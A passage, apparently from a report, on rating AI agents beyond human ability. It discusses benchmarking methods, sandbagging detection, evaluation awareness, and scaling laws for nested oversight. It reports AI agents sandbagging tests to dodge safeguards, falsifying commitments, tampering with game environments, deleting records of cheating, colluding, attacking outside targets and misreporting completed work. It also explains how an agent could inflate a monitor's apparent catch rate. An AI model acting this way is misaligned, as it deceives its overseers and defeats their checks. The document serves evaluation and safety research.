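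The evaluator can calculate a minimum error rate from contradictory verdicts. Suppose a monitor changes its verdict on 6% of files when someone renames the variables without changing what the code does. One of the two verdicts on each of these files must be wrong, so at least 3% of all the verdicts are wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because the monitor may give both versions of a file the same wrong verdict.

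### Accepting an answer until someone refutes it

An expert can take weeks to check a fifty-page proof but may need only minutes to check a claim that line 12 doesn't follow from line 11. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) base a method called critique-resilient benchmarking on this difference. An answer counts as correct if no opponent has managed to show that it is wrong. The conference version, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, compares this to a courtroom.

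One model, the benchmarker, writes a question and answers it. A second model, the answerer, may object that the question is ambiguous or that the benchmarker's answer is wrong. If the objection succeeds, the question is dropped. Otherwise the answerer gives its own answer, and the benchmarker must either accept it or point to a specific fault, such as a counterexample or a missing step. The two models may debate an objection for up to five turns each. The other models then vote on it, and if they disagree, a person rules on that specific objection without having to grade the whole answer.

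Marro and colleagues tried the method on eight models and 44 areas of mathematics, which produced 352 questions and 2,464 answers. They fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that the answer stands = answerer's strength − benchmarker's strength − extra difficulty of the question

The model correctly predicted 92% of the results left out of the fit, compared with 65% for always predicting the more common result. Rank correlations with three mathematics competitions were between 0.82 and 0.85. Human experts spent about 90 hours on their rulings.

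Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with weaker models to test whether people could still judge objections about work beyond their own ability. GPT-3.5 could write a valid question in only 8 of the 44 areas, but with a weak model like this as the judge, the ranking still correlated at least 0.98 with the one based on human rulings. This is evidence that recognizing a specific error takes less skill than avoiding it. However, the eight models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, so a judge could make several mistakes without changing their order. Separating two models of nearly equal strength would be a harder test.

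The method works only in fields where errors have short proofs. Its results also depend on the critics, because a benchmarker that can't find a subtle error accepts the answer, and the answerer wins. A model whose mistakes are hard to spot will therefore get a higher rating than one that makes the same number of obvious mistakes, which is a serious drawback for anyone worried about deliberate deception.

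An evaluator can estimate what share of errors the critics miss by planting errors in correct answers. If the critics find 80% of the planted errors and refute 10% of the agent's own answers, the agent's true error rate is about 10% / 0.8 = 12.5%. This assumes that the agent's own errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, but a superhuman agent's errors may be harder to find.

### Rewarding questions that divide the field

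*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents SepaRank, a method that tries to rate models without anyone having to decide which answers are true. One model writes a yes-or-no question and secretly commits to an answer. The other models each state a probability that the committed answer is yes.

The proposer's reward is the variance of the solvers' probabilities. If two solvers answer 0.9 and two answer 0.1, the reward is 0.16. If all four give the same answer, whether 0.9 or 0.5, it is zero. A yes-or-no version of "What number am I thinking of?" earns no reward, because sensible solvers will all answer 0.5. The reward is also meant to discourage puzzles that rely on hidden prime factors, for the same reason.

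Each solver's loss is the squared difference between its probability and the committed answer, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the proposer committed to yes, a solver that answered 0.9 loses 0.01 and one that answered 0.1 loses 0.81. A solver that answers 0.5 loses 0.25 whether the committed answer is yes or no. In each round, the method puts each model's average reward as a proposer and average loss as a solver on a common scale, weights them equally, and adds the result to the model's total.

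*how to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, a post about the paper, reports a trial with 11 models. They played ten games of 20 rounds, with five solvers for each question. The questions were in ordinary language in one version and about the output of a short program in the other. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions. GPT-4o mini came last with an average loss of 0.388, which is worse than it would have got by always answering 0.5.

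The programs also showed whether proposers committed to the true answer. They did so in 87% of cases, but false commitments earned proposers 2.4 times the reward of honest ones. GPT-5.5 had the highest score and was the least honest, sometimes alternating between true and false answers to the same type of question. Claude Opus 4.8 was honest 97.5% of the time and ranked lower than expected in the program version.

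Solvers answer before they see the commitment, so a lie can increase the variance only if some of them suspect it. After a few false commitments, suspicious solvers start to hedge while trusting ones still report what the program does, and their disagreement earns the proposer a reward. Part of the difference may instead come from hard programs, where the proposer is more likely to get the answer wrong by accident and the solvers are more likely to disagree anyway. Either way, SepaRank partly measures how well a model can bluff and predict bluffs. Rewarding only true commitments would fix this for programs, but it would require a way to check the answer, which the method was supposed to avoid.

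### What agreement with existing tests can establish

SepaRank scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the models' average scores on established benchmarks. With only 11 models, the 95% range is roughly 0.8 to 0.98. The comparison required meaningful benchmark scores, so it covered only models that existing tests can measure.

The correlation therefore can't confirm that SepaRank works for models above that range. In Manheim's chess example, the grandmasters' grades would have agreed closely with the programs' true strength for decades and then stopped agreeing just when the programs became superhuman. The correlations for the puzzle duels and critique-resilient benchmarking have the same limitation.

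A better test is to recreate the problem at a lower level of ability. The evaluator could choose two strong models whose difference on checkable tasks is already known, and use only much weaker models as judges, critics or solvers. If the method still ranks the strong models correctly, it has worked at least once on models more capable than its judges. The experiment with GPT-3.5 as a judge was a step in this direction, although it compared the rankings with human judgments rather than known answers.

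### Scales that don't depend on the other contestants

Contests and SepaRank rate each agent relative to the others, so the scale can drift as the pool changes. Another approach is to measure the difficulty of each question directly. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, does this with C-test ONE, in which an agent has to continue a sequence. One sequence lists the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols, beginning H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O. A language model writes the rule first and then produces the sequence from it, so the test can include questions that the model could not have solved without knowing the rule.

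A small language model, such as Qwen3-14B, serves as the measuring instrument. It sees the start of the sequence and receives a hint. The difficulty of the question, in bits, is the smallest value of

−log₂(probability of the hint) + log₂(number of tokens used)

among all the hints that lead the small model to the right continuation. The probability is the one the small model itself assigns to the hint after seeing the start of the sequence. A hint with a probability of one in a million costs about 20 bits. If the model then needs about 1,000 tokens to work out the answer, that adds 10 bits, for a total of 30. Each further bit doubles the work for someone who tries possible hints from the most to the least likely.

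A question also needs a clear answer. The letters a, b, b, c, c could continue with another c, if each letter appears one more time than the letter before it, or with d, if every letter after a appears twice. Hernández-Orallo rejects a question if a competing rule of similar complexity predicts a different continuation. He started with 151 sequences, and 51 passed all the checks with Qwen3-14B.

He gave these 51 questions to 12 models. Difficulty in bits had a correlation of −0.79 with success, so the measure predicts which questions models get wrong. The models' estimated abilities had a correlation of 0.76 with a widely used index of AI capability, which covers ten of the 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model on the test, should solve fewer than a third of questions above 190 bits, and the hardest question is 380 bits. The test could therefore measure much stronger models, although it has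 few questions that hard.

The number of bits depends on which small model is used to measure it. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated success rate falls below one third at 190 bits with Qwen3-14B, 178 with Phi-4, and 283 with Qwen3-8B. The last figure is an extrapolation, because the hardest question that Qwen3-8B could certify had only 190 bits. Measured difficulties are also upper limits, since there may be an undiscovered hint that takes fewer bits. But evaluators can download and store all three small models, so a score measured with one of them should keep its meaning for years. Skill at continuing sequences may not predict skill at anything dangerous.

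Another kind of absolute scale uses the human population as its reference. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, define the level of a task as

level = −log_B(share of the world's population that would succeed)

If the base B is 10, one person in ten can do a level 1 task and one in 1,000 can do a level 3 task. The researchers estimate a suitable base for each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. Their human data come from sources such as the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, which cover only certain groups, so they asked a language model to estimate how the whole world would do, given the tested group's results and background. They compared such estimates with real results for groups with detailed data, and the errors of the best version were small.

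This makes "human level" much more precise than a comparison with whichever people were easiest to recruit. Romero and colleagues found, for example, that current AI systems are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. But the scale can't measure superhuman ability, because a task that nobody can do has no finite level. The highest finite level is about 9.9, for a task that only one of the world's roughly 8 billion people can do. The highest levels are also the hardest to estimate, because a school test contains few questions that only one person in a million could answer.

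### Choosing a method

The best choice depends mainly on what can expose a wrong answer:

| Kind of task | Method | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check the answer, as with puzzles or faster code | Direct scoring, or contests in which models set the problems | Require proposers to solve their own problems again without notes |
| The truth comes out later, as with diagnoses and forecasts | Record the answers now and score them later, with consistency checks in the meantime | Follow up the cases in which the agent disagreed with the experts |
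| Nobody knows the answers, but they must fit together, as with scores for chess positions | Consistency checks | Keep some checks secret, and don't treat a pass as proof of skill |
| The work is long, but its errors have short proofs, as with mathematics and software | Critique-resilient benchmarking | Plant errors to measure how many the critics miss |
| Nobody can check the answers or specific objections to them | SepaRank, as an experiment | Look for rewards from false commitments |
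| The evaluator needs to compare agents tested years apart | C-test ONE | Use several measuring models and store copies of them |
| The question is how an agent compares with people | Scales based on the world's population | Don't extend them beyond the best humans |

Most real jobs combine several kinds of task. If an agent writes a large program, for example, a computer can measure the program's speed and run its tests, and rival models can look for specific faults in the design. The evaluator can also ask the agent for the risk of failure in several equivalent ways and check whether its answers contradict each other. If the program does well on the automatic tests but critics keep finding serious faults, the tests are probably missing something important, and the evaluator shouldn't average the two results into one rating.

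Evaluators still can't rate agents on some kinds of work. If an agent recommends a national economic policy, the outcome may take decades to appear, and nobody will see what would have happened under a different policy. Critics can find errors in the calculations and contradictions in the forecasts, but an evaluator who can't tell good policies from bad ones has no basis for estimating how often the agent's recommendation would beat an expert's.

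## Checking that the agent tried and kept to the rules

Every rating assumes that the agents tried to win and kept to the rules. If either assumption is false, the software still prints a rating, and the range around it may be just as narrow as usual.

### Losing on purpose

In chess, sandbagging means losing games on purpose to lower one's rating. According to Chess.com's *What is a Sandbagger?*, players often do it to enter tournaments for weaker players, where they can easily win prizes.

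Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, give the formulas that determine how quickly this works. US Chess updates ratings in much the same way as FIDE, but with

K = 800/(N′ + m)

where m is the number of games in the tournament and N′ measures how reliable the old rating is. For a player with a rating of 1,700 and 30 earlier games, N′ is 20. If he deliberately loses all five games of a tournament against opponents of his own strength, he scores 0 instead of the expected 2.5. K is 32, so he loses 80 points. Two more tournaments like this would bring him down to about 1,440, but US Chess doesn't let an established player fall much more than 200 points below his peak. If his peak was 1,700, he stops at 1,500.

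He then plays an opponent rated 1,600. Based on their ratings, his expected score is 36%, so the forecast is a loss. But he is still as strong as a 1,700 player, which makes his real expected score 64%.

US Chess has a second kind of floor for prize winners. If a player wins $4,000 or more in an under-1,800 section, their rating can't drop below 1,800 afterwards. A post in the US Chess forum thread *Money Floors* explains that some players won a large prize and then immediately lost the rating points before the next big tournament. Both floors rely on evidence of how well the player once played, so they would not work against an AI agent that had held back since its first test.

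An AI agent could have a reason to underperform on purpose. Companies may add safeguards when a model does well enough on tests of dangerous abilities, and *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a summary of research from December 2025, points out that a model could avoid those safeguards by doing worse on the tests. A very strong agent can look much weaker by throwing only a few games. If it would normally beat an opponent 99% of the time, its lead is about 800 Elo points. If it throws one game in ten, it wins 89% and its lead appears to be only 365.

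The effect on a safety claim can be just as large. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of a coding agent's flaws when the agent is trying to hide them. During the test, the agent makes four out of five flaws so obvious that the monitor always catches them. The monitor then catches 96% of the flaws in the test, which would support a claim that it catches at least 95%. Once the agent tries to hide all its flaws, the monitor will miss 20% of them, five times the rate in the test.

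### Improbable patterns of answers

An agent that holds back may fail easy questions and still get hard ones right. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested whether patterns like this can expose it. They fitted a statistical model from educational testing to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks:

log-odds of a right answer = a × (model's ability − question's difficulty)

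This is the formula from *MathDuels* with an added factor a, which measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones.

Once the difficulties are known, an evaluator can calculate how probable any set of answers is for a model of a given ability. The fit score is

(log-probability of the answers − its expected value)/(its standard deviation)

Suppose a test has ten easy questions, which a certain model should get right 90% of the time, and ten hard ones, which it should get right 10% of the time:

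| Model | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Total | Fit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 10 | −4.5 |

The totals are the same, but B's exact pattern of answers is about 530,000 times less probable than A's. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues flagged any score of −0.87 or below, a threshold they chose so that 10% of ordinary models would also be flagged.

They tried the method on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests where refusing is the "right" answer. Their sandbagging models were therefore pretending to be more cautious than usual, not less capable. A prompt told each model that it was in an evaluation and should be as careful as possible. Some models did this on every request, some only on the type of harm they were normally worst at refusing, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. These are the numbers of runs the fit score flagged, for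 three wordings of the prompt:

| When the model was extra cautious | Plain | Persona | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its weakest category | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| After a trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| On every request | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The result in the last row is poor because a model that is more cautious about everything looks like an honest, cautious model. A second test, which compares the model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate, much as a rating floor does, caught 84% of these runs. Together, the two tests caught 94% to 97% of each kind of run.

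Even if a test detects that a model is holding back in ten out of ten runs, its true detection rate could be only about 75%. False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose one model in 20 holds back, and the test catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags about 10% of the rest. Only about a third of the flagged models will really be holding back, so a flag is a reason to investigate but not enough to conclude that a model held back.

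Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also warn that they tested only models prompted to sandbag, and that a scheming model that varied its answers more cleverly might be harder to catch. An agent that knew which questions were hard could fail those first, so its errors would look like a weaker agent's. If the agent was new, there would also be no earlier estimate to compare it with, so it could pass both tests.

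The fit score can also be applied to games, with opponents in place of questions, but there an agent can score poorly even when it is trying. KataGo's losses to a beginner-level adversary would give it a terrible fit score, although it was trying to win every game.

### Models that suspect a test

An agent that can recognize tests can hold back during them and not elsewhere. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. But the researchers asked the models to judge, so these figures don't show how often models consider on their own whether they are being tested.

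Some of this ability may just be recognizing the format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of 37 open models scored 71% on a similar measure. The best score fell to 62% on prompts where a test could look like casual chat and a real request could look like a benchmark question.

They also tested whether the framing of a harmful request changes how often models comply. On average, 35 models complied with 18.0% of the requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Calling the situation hypothetical made almost no difference on average, but it raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. An evaluator therefore can't apply the same correction to every model.

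Suspecting that a situation is simulated can even make an agent's behavior worse. During a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behavior as important evidence even if the model appears to believe that nobody involved is real.

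The useful quantities for a forecast are how often the model suspects a test and how much its behavior changes when it does. Suppose it misbehaves in 2% of tasks it thinks are real and 0.2% of tasks it thinks are tests. If it suspects half of the test tasks, the measured rate is 1.1%. If it suspects 95% of them, the measured rate is 0.29%, about a seventh of the 2% rate in real use, assuming it never suspects a test there.

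Anthropic measured something close to the first quantity for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal states linked suspicion of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how this suspicion changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. The objection seems right, because without such an estimate readers can't tell how to adjust the test results.

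Building a test from real conversations can make a model less likely to suspect that it is being tested. In 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and had the new model write the next reply. The new model suspected a test about as rarely as models do in real use, and far less often than in ordinary tests. The researchers then compared their forecasts with what happened after release. Among types of misbehavior whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. Forecasts based on a test made of deliberately difficult prompts were correct in 7 of 13.

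The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. Most were within a factor of two to five, but across all 20 types of misbehavior they were no better on average than assuming nothing would change. The worst forecast was for a kind of cheating called calculator hacking, which the researchers expected in 1.7 replies per 100,000. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers think this happened mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the model's tools accurately, which they may be able to fix.

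### Winning outside the game

Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) had language models play against a much stronger chess engine. The models sometimes altered the game's environment instead of trying to win on the board. Anyone who had used chess ratings to forecast a loss was then wrong about the recorded result, even though the engine was the better chess player.

Suppose a model with a rating of 1,500 plays an engine rated 3,500. It should score about one point in 100,000 games. If the record shows five wins in 100, the fitted rating for the model is about 2,990, which is stronger than any human. The real explanation is in the formula

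recorded win rate = c + (1 − c) × p

where p is the chance of winning by playing chess and c is the chance of getting a win recorded by other means. When p is tiny, almost every recorded win comes from c, and a chess rating contains no information about c.

The prompt partly determines how much such results show about a model's normal behavior. An agent told to win by any means may reasonably think changing the environment is allowed. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) cites the chess study as evidence that models may cheat without being prompted to, and suggests that newer models need less encouragement to misbehave than older ones.

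Their own evidence comes from a competition for examples of misbehavior, which received 295 entries. In one winning entry, an agent that had to solve a puzzle by hand wrote a program to solve it. When the game detected this, the agent tried to delete the record of its cheating. The prompt explicitly forbade programming, so this is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. But contestants could keep rewriting their prompts until an agent misbehaved, and the organizers did not test other wordings, so the entries show that agents can misbehave but not how often they do. To estimate c, an evaluator should state the rules clearly, try several neutral wordings, and report the rate for each.

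*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, though no prompt asked for it. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, so a skill rating doesn't help predict c. Asking the models was also unreliable. They didn't always admit what they had done, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often left it out of their written reasoning.

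The largest known case began in an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

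The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built in that check, so the scorer would have accepted some answers obtained by cheating. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary of the report that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The investigators may have missed things because they had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the transcripts.

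Communication between agents matters as much to a rating as cheating does, because the results of hundreds of agents that share one trick aren't independent.

An evaluator can include some impossible tasks, since any recorded success on them must come from cheating or a scoring error. Suppose an agent appears to solve 60% of the ordinary tasks and 12% of the impossible ones. If it cheats only when it can't solve a task, and its cheating works equally often on both kinds of task, its true success rate on the ordinary tasks is (0.60 − 0.12)/0.88, or about 55%. Impossible tasks also seem to provoke some of the worst behavior, so the evaluator should run them only in a well-secured environment.

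### What to record

Both assumptions become premises of any safety claim based on the rating, so the evaluator needs records that could show them to be false:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, with the rules and any reward for winning | To judge whether the wording invited cheating |
| The result of every task or game, not just the total | To calculate fit scores |
| Earlier ratings of the same agent | To notice a sudden drop |
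| How often the agent suspected a test, in testing and in real use | To estimate how far the test results carry over |
| Logs stored where the agent can't change them | To find cheating and communication between agents |
| Apparent successes on impossible tasks | To estimate how many other successes are false |

Some of the evidence has to come from the developer. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a checklist that OpenAI answered about GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, and the review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. AISI's results suggest that such reviews are better at finding problems than at ruling them out.

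The evaluator should mark each doubtful result and recalculate the rating with those results counted the other way. Suppose a monitor catches 190 of 200 planted flaws, which gives it a lead of 512 points, but reviewers think the agent made six of those it caught obvious on purpose. Nobody knows whether the monitor would have caught better-hidden versions. If it would have missed all six, its catch rate is 92% and its lead is 424 points, so the evaluator should report both leads.

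How to count a win outside the rules depends on the forecast. If an agent gets a flaw past the monitor by tampering with the monitor's files, that doesn't show it hides flaws well, so the evaluator should leave the win out of a rating for that skill. But if the forecast is that no flaw will reach users, the evaluator should count it as a failure of the monitor like any other.

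## Deciding which safety claims the ratings support

A company whose AI agent writes software might want to claim that the agent won't get a planted flaw past the company's defenses, that the monitor will catch the agent's errors, and that the agent will complete its tasks. Ratings can help support all three claims, but each has its own premises, so a test that supports one claim may be irrelevant to the others.

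| Claim | Premise | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will fail against this defense | It tried as hard in the test as it ever will | Compare the result with earlier ratings, and look for improbable patterns of failure |
| | It won't find a much better method later | Search for the best attacker, with a stated budget |
| | It can't go around the defense | Attack the whole system, including the monitor's files and logs |
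| This overseer will catch the agent's errors | The agent's own errors are as easy to notice as the planted ones | Follow up finished work and count the errors that came to light later |
| | The overseer doesn't just flag everything | Count false alarms on clean work |
| | The rating gap is right for this pair | Test this overseer on this agent's work |
| The agent will succeed at the task we set | It will try to | Compare its results in tests and in real use |
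| | Its skill carries over to this task | Hold back similar tasks and predict the results |
| | The score covers everything we care about | Look for side effects and broken rules |

The first two claims are easy to confuse. A planted flaw can fail because it doesn't work, so the agent can lose even when the monitor catches nothing. The monitor also has to catch honest mistakes, which the agent isn't trying to hide and may not know about.

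If an agent holds back during the tests, the company will overestimate its defenses and underestimate how well the agent can do its ordinary work. If the agent tries during the tests but stops trying afterward, its ordinary work will fall short of the forecast. But the claim that it won't beat the defenses still holds, because an agent that isn't trying to plant flaws will get even fewer of them through.

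### Goals and side effects

A rating predicts that an agent will reach the goal of the game. We can't learn from it what else the agent wants, or how its moves will affect anything outside the game. This hardly matters in chess, where a move only changes the board. But an agent with access to a company's computers can affect much more than its task, and under Vingean uncertainty, the evaluator can't foresee its actions. In Yudkowsky's airport example, the passenger can be confident of catching her flight without knowing whether the friend driving her will run red lights on the way.

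Suppose two coding agents each complete 95% of their tasks, but one deletes a file without permission in 1 session out of 1,000 and the other in 1 out of 20. If the score counts only completed tasks, both agents get the same rating, and testing them on more tasks won't reveal the difference.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them, and a similar share involved serious attempts to evade monitoring. One agent that was supposed to update a set of tests deleted one it couldn't get to work, then said it had converted the tests. A score based on whether the remaining tests pass would count that session as a success.

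*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes some cheating by models to their putting the conditions for winning ahead of explicit or implied rules. It isn't clear whether greater skill makes such cheating more or less common. A more skilled agent knows more ways to reach its goal, including ways nobody thought to forbid, but AISI found no consistent link between capability and cheating.

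An evaluator can deal with part of the problem by changing what counts as a loss. If deleting a file without permission counts as one, the two agents in the example will get different ratings. *ODCV-Bench* tests for a wider range of violations. In each of its 40 scenarios, an agent has a performance figure to improve, but improving it conflicts with legal, ethical or safety rules. The benchmark measures how often the agent commits a violation rated at least 3 on a severity scale from 0 to 5. In one version the agent is explicitly told to improve the figure, and in the other it is only under pressure to do so. But an evaluator can only penalize side effects that someone has thought of and can detect, and a superhuman agent may cause others.

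### When a limit on success is enough

The best reply to the objection is that some safety claims don't depend on the agent's goals. For planted flaws, the risk is

P(harm) ≤ P(agent tries) × P(it succeeds if it tries) + P(harm by accident or by another route)

Nobody can reliably measure the probability that the agent tries to get a flaw past the monitor, but it can't be more than 1. Suppose the best attacker anyone has found succeeds with 2% of its flaws, and the agent is no better at this. Then the risk from each planted flaw is at most 2%, whatever the agent wants and whichever method it chooses.

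The risk over a longer period depends on what the company does when it catches the agent. If the agent plants 200 flaws one after another, and each has an independent 2% chance of getting through, at least one will get through about 98% of the time. If the company shuts the agent down the first time the monitor catches it, the figure falls to 2%, because the agent can do harm only if its very first flaw succeeds. (An agent that plants ten flaws at once has about an 18% chance of getting at least one through, so the company should also limit how much work it accepts before checking.)

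The reply seems right for this one kind of harm, because the evaluator has replaced a question about motives with one about ability, which ratings can help answer. The 2% could still be too low, since the agent may have held back during the search that produced it or may later find an attack like the ring attack on KataGo.

The reply also doesn't address the last term of the formula. An agent that deletes a customer database to free up disk space isn't trying to get anything past the monitor, and a monitor that looks for planted flaws may not detect the deletion. The company would need a separate limit for accidents, and another for each route that avoids the monitor.

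A limit on success also cannot support the third claim, that the agent will do its job. The company wants an agent that is very good at programming and bad at hiding flaws from the monitor. Whether it can have both depends on how quickly each skill improves as models become more generally capable.

### A rating model for oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems with people or models less capable than those systems. The researchers treated it as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat the oversight. They gave each model two Elo ratings, one for each role, because a model may be much better at finding flaws than at planting them. The usual Elo formula then gives the overseer's chance of winning, based on its rating as an overseer minus its opponent's rating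 in the other role.

They then compared these ratings with general ability, g. In their model, a rating in the game starts on a low plateau, because a model needs some minimum ability to play at all. Between two thresholds, g₁ and g₂, it rises in a straight line:

rating in the game = low plateau + α × (g − g₁)

Above g₂, the rating in the game stays on a high plateau because there is nothing left to gain. If α is 0.5, an extra 100 points of general ability add 50 points in the game.

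Engels and colleagues first tried this on Counting-to-21. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then adding 5 − k whenever the opponent adds k, which brings the total to 6, 11, 16 and finally 21. The researchers had language models write programs for the game, then played the programs against each other. The ratings were flat for the weakest models, rose with general ability, and leveled off once the models found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models didn't fit the curve well.

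This is a fairly easy test for the model, since a game with a simple winning strategy will always have a top plateau. We can learn little from it about where the plateaus are in a game such as searching code for planted flaws, or whether today's AI models are near them.

### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues tested up to 14 models in four games. The last column gives their estimate of how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimates allow for a chain of overseers and use the number of steps that gives the highest success rate.

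| Game | What the overseer has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the enemy | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a planted flaw | Both sides improve, overseers more slowly | 10.0% |
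| Wargames | Contain an AI in a role-play | Overseers improve, the AI player stays level | 9.4% |

Debate is promising because stronger debaters were no better at defeating the judge. In each debate, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge chose between them using only the transcript. Judges with greater general ability did better on three of the four question sets. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions, general ability made little difference for either judges or debaters. Each set had only 20 questions.

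A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. The debate judges' 51.7% is therefore only slightly better than chance in a one-step chain. In a two-step chain, picking at random would succeed only 25% of the time, so the same 51.7% would mean that the judges had some skill.

Backdoor Code shows how one of the first two safety claims can be true when the other is false. More capable models planted working flaws more often, but those flaws were no harder to detect. If a model fails to produce a working flaw, the overseer wins without detecting anything. Suppose a weak model produces working flaws half the time and a strong one always does, and the overseer catches 60% of the working flaws from either. The overseer wins 80% of its games against the weak model and 60% against the strong one, a difference of 170 rating points,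 although its ability to catch flaws is the same in both cases.

The overseer's rating has a similar weakness. The overseer wins whenever it flags a program with a planted flaw, so one that flagged every program would never lose. A company could not use a monitor like that, so its evaluator should also count how often the monitor flags clean code.

### Overseers that vouch for each other

In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees one that is a little stronger. If this works, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still, and so on up to the model that the company wants to control. The whole chain fails if any step fails. When one point of general ability is worth one point in the game for both sides, and all n steps are the same size, Engels and colleagues give the chance of success as

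P(success) = [1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n)

G is the gap in general ability between the final model and the first overseer, and D is the gap between their ratings in the game.

Suppose G is 400 and the game gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an opponent with the same general ability. The final model's extra ability exactly cancels this advantage, so D is zero and one step succeeds 50% of the time.

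With two steps, the company adds a model halfway between them. The first overseer is 200 points ahead of this model in the game, so it wins 76% of the time. The halfway model then becomes the overseer and is 200 points ahead of the final model, which gives it a 76% chance too. The chain succeeds 0.76 × 0.76 = 58% of the time. Each extra step makes the individual games easier but adds another chance to fail, and with four steps the second effect is already larger:

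| Steps | Overseer's lead in each game | Chance of winning each game | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game favors the overseer by 400 points | | | |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 300 | 85% | 52% |
| Game favors neither side | | | |
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | −200 | 24% | 6% |
| 4 | −100 | 36% | 2% |

Engels and colleagues proved that one step is always best when the overseer has no advantage. The overseer is then more likely to lose than win each game, so adding games only lowers its chance of success. If the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number of steps is about G × ln(10)/400, where G is the rating gap. That gives 2.3 steps for a gap of 400 points and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500.

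Nesting can therefore increase an overseer's advantage only if the overseer already has one. It helps only moderately here, since the best chain in the table still fails 42% of the time.

### How far to trust these estimates

The biggest gap in the argument is that winning a game doesn't make a model trustworthy. If a monitor catches a model planting a flaw, that is evidence against using that model as the next monitor. For nested oversight to work, the overseer has to train or correct the stronger model so that it becomes trustworthy, and none of the four games includes that step. Engels and colleagues list training methods as a subject for future work.

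The formula also treats the steps as independent. If each of two steps succeeds 76% of the time, the chain could succeed anywhere from 52% of the time, if the two overseers never fail together, to 76%, if they always fail together. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence could make the errors larger or smaller. More worryingly, a model might behave well until it becomes the overseer and then deliberately let the next model through. The formula would count the first step as a success and still use a success rate for the second step that holds only if the overseer is trying.

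The measure of general ability is another weak point. Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena scores, which they acknowledge are imperfect, and the problem has since become worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and the much newer Claude Fable 5.2 are practically tied in general chat, so the rating model would treat them as equally capable if Opus 4.6 were overseeing Fable 5.2.

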